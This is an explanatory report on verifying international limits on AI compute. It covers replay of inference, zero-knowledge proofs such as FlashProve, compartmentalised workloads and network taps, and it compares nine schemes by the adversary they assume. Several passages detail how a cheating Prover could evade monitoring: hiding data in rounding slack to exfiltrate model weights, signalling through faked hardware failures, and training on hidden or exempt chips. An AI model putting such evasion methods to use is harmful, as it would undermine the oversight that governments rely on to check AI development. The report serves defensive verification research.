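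Re-computation can be useful even when it is not exact. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a system in which neither side trusts the other's hardware, and the Prover must show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly selected output well. The better the prediction, the less room there is for hidden data. If re-computation predicts 99 tokens in every 100 with certainty and leaves two equally likely options for the remaining one, the Prover can hide at most one bit per 100 tokens. A service producing a million tokens a second could then leak 10,000 bits a second, which is still a very slow way to leak the weights of a trillion-weight model.

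Replay shows that a declared program produced a declared answer, but not that the program was harmless. A program described as inference could be adjusting a model's weights. Inspectors could read the code to find out, but a leading company's code contains valuable trade secrets. Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose compartmentalised workloads, in which the Prover divides its work into separate pieces, with limits on each piece's input, output and compute that are too tight for training. These limits apply whatever the code does, so inspectors do not have to read it.

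Suppose, for illustration, that each piece starts from approved weights and is limited to at most 1 megabyte of input, 10 kilobytes of output and 10^16 FLOPs. Answering a long request of 6,000 tokens with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token takes about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOPs, and the text fits easily within the input and output limits. A training run of 10^24 FLOPs would need at least 100 million pieces. Each would have to pass on its changes to the weights, but a full update to a trillion-weight model takes up a terabyte, 100 million times the output limit.

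The limits have to be tight, because a small fine-tuning adjustment may be only a few megabytes. The Verifier must also ensure that nothing stays in memory between pieces, which raises the problem of memory wipes again. Compartments can rule out training on the monitored chips, but they do not stop a Prover from using the answers as training data on hidden chips.

### Does exact replay slow ordinary work?

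A common objection to exact replay is that making AI chips give identical results every time would slow down the work customers pay for.

Results differ because rounding depends on the order of addition. If a calculator that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. AI chips split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles at once).

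One remedy is to write software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab did this, which reduced throughput by about 20 per cent, and it has since reported a reduction of 5 per cent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 models.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* instead proposes leaving the software unchanged and recording what determines the order in which numbers are added. The Verifier needs to know the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while the model is running, so the extra record is one whole number per step. Cankaya found that, with these conditions fixed, two popular inference programs gave identical results every time, even on different physical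 chips of the same model. The exceptions were some AI models with weights compressed to integers, because certain routines for unpacking them add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

Cankaya's software simulation of the chips' rounding runs on ordinary processors. It exactly matched all 71 million intermediate values in a complete attention block, one of the main components of a language model. The Verifier could therefore check a result without owning any AI chip.

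Such imitation is slow, but checking only a sample keeps the amount of computation low. Cankaya considers a sample of 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, answered by a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Allowing for a tenfold overhead, about 30 server processors could check the sample in a day. If one record in a thousand were false, the check would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

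Rounding can even help the Verifier. If a Prover secretly adds its own requests to a declared batch, the larger batch usually changes the rounding of the declared answers, and replay reveals the difference. Software whose rounding doesn't depend on batch size would remove this clue, so an agreement might require ordinary software even where a fully uniform version adds no overhead.

This evidence largely answers the objection for inference with widely used software. It is less reassuring for the private systems of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose overhead outsiders cannot measure. The program that imitates the chips has reproduced only a small model with 4 billion weights, and only on NVIDIA hardware. Cankaya did not test training, which more often uses routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Routines that add in a predictable order exist, and leading developers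 already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce.

### A proof instead of a second run

Zero-knowledge proofs let the Verifier check a model's answers without its equipment handling the Prover's secrets. The Prover commits to the model's weights once, then proves, for each answer the Verifier selects, that this model gave it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that such proofs need no trusted hardware and that anyone can check them, which could help a government convince sceptical allies that a violation took place. Their main disadvantage is the amount of computation needed to produce them.

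That cost fell sharply in November 2026, when Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development and show customers which model they are using.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of the prototype on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes. Proving an answer then took about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

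No company could afford this for every answer, but a Verifier needs proofs only for a sample.

| Share of answers proved | Extra computing at 72 times the normal cost | Extra computing at 94 times |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 7,200% | 9,400% |
| 1 in 100 | 72% | 94% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.72% | 0.94% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0072% | 0.0094% |

One H100 with 24 processor cores can prove about 110 tokens a second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds to prove. It could produce 3,000 of these proofs in less than eight hours, enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 0.1 per cent of answers were false. In Cankaya's earlier example, which used an older proof system and a smaller model, 3,000 proofs would have taken a single chip about four weeks. The Verifier needs about 21 seconds to check each FlashProve proof on a single processor thread, so it could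 check all 3,000 in under 18 hours without any AI chips.

The software still needs scrutiny, even though the team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol rejects false claims and reveals no secrets. Pogorelec reports that the Lean proofs do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system. The Verifier should worry about the checking program, because a fault there could make it accept a false claim. A slow reference version written in Lean reduces that risk, and it agreed with the fast version on every test proof. The program that makes the proofs has no such formal backing. An error there might leak the Prover's secrets, so the Prover has more reason to audit it.

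A valid proof also doesn't show whether the same chips did other work. Proofs would therefore replace the re-computation in Cankaya's isolated room, but verifiers would still need the taps, the memory checks and the accounting of how busy the chips were. Cankaya treats proofs as a backup plan that may become the better choice as they improve.

### How far the prototypes have got

Each part of such a system is at a different stage of development.

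| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | A written design | A finished device that has withstood expert attack |
| On-chip security features | Commercial products | Protection from an owner with physical access |
| Taps and gateways | Commercial taps for other purposes, and a specification for AI data centres | A tested gateway that both sides can monitor |
| Exact replay of inference | Tests on common software, and an exact imitation of a small model | Tests on the largest models and on private software |
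| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | An open-source prototype, tested on a 400-billion-weight model | Assurance that the code matches the formal proofs |

Taps may be the easiest part to build. According to Cankaya, the Frankfurt stock exchange used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration version of their gateway. Cankaya wants the complete system to be deployable within weeks or months and to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet assembled the whole system and measured its cost.

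The field is small but growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss confidential computing, re-computation, proofs and other ways to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who claims no expertise, judged on 1 December in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools were not ready to deploy. The blogger expects that if a treaty to pause training were signed now, it would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

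Most of the recent progress concerns inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into that approach. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder, but it would let some training continue, which could make an agreement easier to accept. None of the inference prototypes shows whether the same methods would work for a large training run.

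The prototypes also need testing by a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, calls for a red team that controls its own test plan and is free to publish negative results. Cankaya's design particularly needs this because its security depends on how its parts work together. A tap, a one-way link and a replay machine could each pass their own tests and still leave a security gap when connected.

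## How published schemes choose their adversary, and what each choice costs

A gap between a network tap and a replay machine does little harm if the Prover never looks for it. Designers therefore have to make assumptions about how hard the Prover will look and how much it can spend on the search. Most published schemes for international agreements assume a state that will try to cheat. They differ in how strong they assume that state is, and in whether they treat such an opponent as likely or only as a case to prepare for.

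### Nine schemes side by side

| Scheme | Adversary, stated or implied | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A covert Prover, either a company or a state with skilled hackers | Rival governments and reckless companies may break a rule if they think nobody will notice |
| Wasil and colleagues | A state that actively hides data centres or training runs | Other states need early and reliable warning of a violation |
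| Scher and Thiergart | The most capable state attackers, with physical access to the chips and perhaps billions of dollars for defeating the checks | The benefits of advanced AI, and so of cheating, may look very large |
| Baker and colleagues | A state determined to conceal violations, perhaps with help from chip suppliers | States may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same |
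| Harack and colleagues | A state that can train across scattered sites, benefits from rapid progress in methods and has military secrets to protect | The conclusions should survive technical and political change |
| FlexHEG (Petrie and colleagues) | A chip owner who may tamper with the device, and rivals who distrust each other | There may be no inspector whom every party would trust with a close view of its AI work |
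| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | A competent government that hides a small share of its chips | A small secret project could catch up if a pause lasts long enough |
| Cankaya | Two hostile states, each in league with its own companies; one wants to cheat and the other to steal | A design for the hardest case should also work in easier ones |
| Company compute disclosures (Lifland; Dean and Larsen) | A company that misclassifies its work or uses compute the auditors can't see | Nearly every stricter proposal needs the same records |

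Some of these assumptions are forecasts and others are safety margins. Scher and Thiergart expect government attackers because they picture a future in which governments play a major part in AI development. They also warn against judging what a state could do by what companies do today, since a state that badly wants a model can pay for a training method that a company may avoid as too expensive. Harack and colleagues assume harsh conditions mainly to test their designs, as does Cankaya. Negotiators should not rely on a design that fails against an opponent they expect, but a design that fails only under the harsher assumptions may still suit a less ambitious agreement.

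Plan A is harder to classify because the AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan therefore recommends competent enforcement without showing that governments could achieve it. Its adversary also becomes more dangerous over time. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the risk that someone would secretly develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would grow the longer it lasted, which is an argument for using a pause to prepare for its end.

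One scheme can also address two kinds of adversary. Shavit thinks that remote reports of chips' logs might be enough to deter most Provers, and adds physical inspections for the best-resourced ones. A domestic regulator that considered attacks by the best-resourced Provers unlikely could start with remote reports and send inspectors only in suspicious cases.

The company disclosures assume the weakest adversary in the table, though not an honest one. Like a company, a state could misclassify its work or use unseen compute, but it has far more means of hiding either.

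### Four levels of assurance

A Verifier can also demand different amounts of evidence about the same chips. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* distinguishes four levels of assurance for a treaty. The overall aim is to make the expected return from cheating negative.

Cankaya and colleagues place their network gateway at level 2, where the Verifier captures fingerprints as evidence of the computation. At level 1, the Verifier does not yet have this evidence. At level 3, replay confirms that the recorded inputs produce the recorded outputs. At level 4, the checkers evaluate whether the computation was legal.

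A Prover could pass level 3 with an accurate record of a forbidden use, which only level 4 would reveal.

Cankaya targets the violation he considers hardest to detect, in which a Prover secretly uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose. An agreement might forbid running covert influence campaigns or helping unapproved users with biological weapons. He argues that a system able to catch this could also catch unapproved models and covert training. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every piece of work, which might be more than governments need if they only want to cap the size of training runs.

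### What drives the choice

A scheme that assumes only ordinary business dishonesty may be adequate for inspecting a company acting alone, but not one acting on its government's orders.

The value of a violation matters too. Scher and Thiergart want checks that raise the resources needed to cheat by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long, so that a four-month run would take over 30 years. They say weaker measures can still be useful, especially in combination.

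The incentive to cheat also depends on the form of the rule. Lifland distinguishes unconditional limits, such as a constant 10 per cent cap on the compute used for AI research, from conditional ones that apply only if, for example, a risk assessment gives a bad result. A conditional limit may slow one company but not its rival. The slowed company then has more to gain from cheating than if both had slowed down, so a conditional rule may need stronger checks.

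Deadlines rule out some designs. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure location reporting built into chips was at least two years away, and that replacing most existing chips would then take more than a year. Cankaya wants equipment that governments could install within months, so he accepts only devices that fit existing chips. The deadline may also come without warning. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation, and suggest that an AI disaster or near miss might do the same.

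According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), an outside summary, the plan has about ten years to work before compute that nobody can track becomes feasible. A verification system that took five years to build would use up half of that time.

Existing hardware limits what a scheme can assume. An H100 keeps no sealed log of its activity, and an operator with full control of the server can reset or forge its usage counters. Shavit observed in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find or modify them all. Because of these chips, Shavit's scheme can reliably detect only training runs above a certain size. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because physical access to data centres can often compensate for missing technology.

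But access exposes secrets. If a treaty covers military and intelligence uses of AI, as Harack and colleagues assume it might, inspectors cannot use any method that lets them read the computations. Negotiators could exempt military chips and use simpler checks for the rest, but they would have to keep the exemption too small to allow a forbidden training run.

### One agreement, four assumptions

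Suppose two states agree to cap every training run at 10^27 FLOPs, and one declares a million H100s. At the full speed Shavit assumes, 10^15 operations a second, each chip performs 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day. The whole stock could reach the cap in about 12 days, and about 31,700 chips could reach it in a year.

If the Prover is honest but careless, records and audits are enough, and nobody would have to open a server. The Prover might lose track of a run or leave a later round of training out of the total by mistake. A million chips can complete at most 315 runs of 10^26 operations in a year, so auditors could examine every run above a tenth of the cap.

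A covert Prover would give those auditors false records, so inspectors have to examine the chips. The calculation below uses Shavit's formula and makes these assumptions:

- The forbidden run reaches at least twice the cap, and the part beyond the cap takes a year on 31,700 chips working at full speed.
- Every declared chip has the logging firmware and takes a snapshot every ten days on average.
- Inspections continue throughout the year, in monitoring periods of 30 days.
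- The Prover cannot forge a training transcript that passes the checks.

Each inspection then has about a 3 per cent chance of finding evidence. About 75 inspections a year, or six a month, give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run. For the same chance of catching a run that only just reaches 10^27, the legal cap would have to be half as high and the Verifier would need about 152 inspections.

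A detection probability of 99.9 per cent takes about 226 inspections. Whether that many are worthwhile depends on whether a cheater who is caught keeps the model. If the cheater loses it, 90 per cent detection deters cheating when the gain is less than nine times the penalty, and 99.9 per cent detection raises that limit to almost a thousand times the penalty. If the cheater keeps it, the limit rises only from 0.9 to 0.999 times the penalty, so the Verifier should put the extra effort into catching the run earlier.

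The assumption about firmware is fragile. If the agreement exempted 3.2 per cent of the declared chips for climate research or military work, a run that reached the cap in a year would fit entirely on the exempt chips, and inspectors would not find it however many other chips they checked.

A circumventing Prover can use chips that it never declared, which the 75 inspections have no chance of finding.

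| Hidden chips | Share of the declared stock | FLOPs in a year at full speed | Time to reach the cap at full speed | Time at 40 per cent of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.2 × 10^26 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 31,700 | 3.2% | 10^27 | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3.2 × 10^27 | 116 days | 289 days |

The Verifier has to know the Prover's true chip stock to within about 3 per cent to rule out a hidden run that reaches the cap in a year. If hidden chips would run at only 40 per cent of full speed, the Verifier could tolerate an error of nearly 8 per cent.

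A Prover could legally train a model with 9 × 10^26 operations on declared chips, then continue training it on 10,000 hidden ones, which would take the total past the cap in under four months. To prevent this, the cap has to include earlier training, and the Verifier needs a record of any weights that leave the declared sites.

Under mutual distrust, the Verifier makes the same 75 inspections, but they must also leak almost nothing. The results are harmless, since 75 pass-or-fail answers fit into ten bytes. The inspectors' equipment is the greater worry. If each inspection lasted eight hours and a hidden transmitter sent 1 kilobit per second, the inspections would leak 270 megabytes a year, enough to describe many training methods. To limit leakage to 10 kilobytes a year, the parties would have to hold each inspection to about 1,070 bits, or one bit every 27 seconds.

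Shavit's option of sending servers to a neutral site without their storage would make that limit easier to meet. Checking the transcripts is harder because the machines that repeat the training must handle the weights. The mutually distrustful case needs about as many inspections as the covert case, but it also needs a secure place to repeat the training, which neither side has yet built.

### When the assumption is wrong

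Assuming too weak an adversary gives a government false confidence. Suppose it believes there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is attempting a forbidden run. After a year of clean inspections with 90 per cent detection, it would lower that estimate to about 0.5 per cent. But this is correct only if every cheater uses declared chips. If half of all cheaters would use hidden chips, which the inspections don't cover, the correct estimate is 2.8 per cent. Even perfect inspection of the declared chips would lower it only to 2.6 per cent. The government might go on restraining its own companies because of clean inspections that could not have detected a run on hidden chips.

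Replay that allows for minor rounding differences would satisfy most customers of a cloud company, but it could let a Prover hide data in the answers it sends out. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in a cluster of 200,000 chips, the Prover could hide about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the Prover controls every answer. Exact replay could close this channel. The Prover could still signal by faking hardware failures, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry only about 1 kilobit a day.

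Assuming too strong an adversary is a less visible mistake, because the result may be an agreement that nobody signs. Cost is one reason, since Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on it. For a million chips at an assumed $30,000 each, his cost targets come to less than $3 billion, and ideally less than $300 million. The 75 inspections in Shavit's scheme would take one inspector about four weeks at the rate Shavit considers realistic. This comparison makes Shavit's scheme look better than it is, because the scheme also needs new firmware and transcript checks and would not detect the forbidden uses that worry Cankaya. Even so, two governments that feared only very large training runs might reasonably choose the cheaper scheme.

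Strict checks also restrict honest work. If the Verifier must be able to explain everything that enters or leaves a site, training one model across several data centres becomes difficult, because the links between them carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to secure. A commenter on Cankaya's paper predicted that if monitoring made chips slow and inconvenient, companies would move serious work to chips outside the system. The Verifier would then monitor a smaller share of AI development, though more reliably.

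Guarding against a more determined adversary also requires more intrusive checks. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state's willingness to accept such checks will depend partly on international tension and on how worried it is about AI. Tension makes a determined cheater more plausible and foreign inspectors less welcome, so the strongest checks may be hardest to agree on when they are most needed. Greater fear of AI could offset this by giving both sides a reason to accept more intrusion.

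Friedman doubts that engineering can remove the need for trust. Under Plan A, the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Monitoring also gives a state no reason to stay in the agreement after its leaders or the balance of power change. The objection is sound against anyone who promises verification without trust, but weaker against the schemes themselves, because a state can reasonably prefer trusting a few things it has examined to trusting a rival's word.

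### Coarse checks first, or robust ones

Researchers disagree about whether to start with simple checks or design for a hostile state from the outset. The main argument for simple checks is that they could be used sooner. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists several things that inspectors could verify now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, where training data came from, and whether developers follow their own safety procedures. Baker and colleagues think Provers will probably be able to get around checks based on chips and monitoring devices until research advances considerably, so early assurance would have to come mainly from people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work.

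Another commenter on Cankaya's paper proposed sorting work into training, inference and "potentially training", using data that cloud providers already collect. Inspectors would treat "potentially training" only as a reason to look closer, not as proof of a violation. This seems a good use of an imprecise detector if there are enough inspectors to follow up the alarms and a foreign Verifier doesn't have to rely on data supplied by the Prover.

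Starting small also gives governments practice. Lifland presents audited company disclosures as a first step towards slowing AI development. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), comes with a plan to introduce it in stages, starting from present conditions. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify some cooperative agreements, such as pooling AI resources for a shared goal. Such agreements would be much less useful than a cap on training, but they would let inspectors and officials learn to work together before more was at stake.

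The opposing case starts from rules that governments are likely to want, such as Cankaya's examples of a requirement that AI systems reason in a form people can monitor and a ban on running any system without approval, even inside the company that built it. Verifiers could learn almost nothing about compliance with either rule from compute totals for training and inference. Cankaya thinks such rules would need checks that withstand a determined opponent if military systems were not exempt and secret cheating could give one side a strategic advantage.

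Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 participants mostly agreed that even the simplest monitoring equipment worth building should work between great powers without trusting either side's chips. Participants stressed that state hackers are easy to underestimate, and that badly designed monitoring equipment could give them a new way in.

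This makes engineering sense because a decision about whose chips to trust affects the wiring, the building and the supply chain, which are harder to change than software. A government that installed equipment suited to honest companies might have to replace it before signing a treaty with a rival. Scher and Thiergart add that most of the methods they studied need years of research, so starting only after a political agreement would be too late.

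Workshop participants were less certain that a finished system would change political decisions. Some thought it would answer the most common argument for racing ahead, which is that nobody can check what a rival is doing. Others expected governments to keep racing because they value the rewards of AI more than they fear the risks. Cankaya also reports that China had almost no research community working on AI treaty verification. A system designed only by Western researchers could be technically robust but unacceptable to the Chinese government.

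Evidence from arms control partly supports both sides. AMC Insights (2026) compares AI regulation with earlier agreements and concludes that regulation is most feasible with less intensive verification. But its model also prioritizes depth of access, because depth helps determine whether verification can work in the political conditions most likely to produce cheating. An agreement with many shallow checks might be easy to sign but still fail when relations worsen.

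The two approaches are compatible if governments do not ask more of an early system than it can deliver. In the hypothetical agreement, the states could begin by requiring reports of runs above 10^27 FLOPs. A concealed run would do limited harm to the other side, because neither state would have stopped its own training. A ban on such runs would make the honest side give up something valuable, so it should wait for a reliable count of the chips and for checks that can withstand a state's efforts to evade them, unless the danger is so urgent that even an unreliable ban is better than none.

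In an emergency, a cruder rule requiring data centres to be switched off could make simple checks much more reliable. Inspectors can confirm a shutdown without reading any data or trusting any chip, and neither side would have to wait for replay equipment. The agreement would still depend on finding hidden sites, and all the useful work the chips could have done would be lost.

Under Cankaya's design, governments that want to keep the chips running could have Provers store records and hand over fingerprints before anyone is ready to replay the work. Better methods could test those records later, but they could not correct a fingerprint made by a compromised tap. The taps are therefore the part that most needs to withstand a hostile state from the first day.
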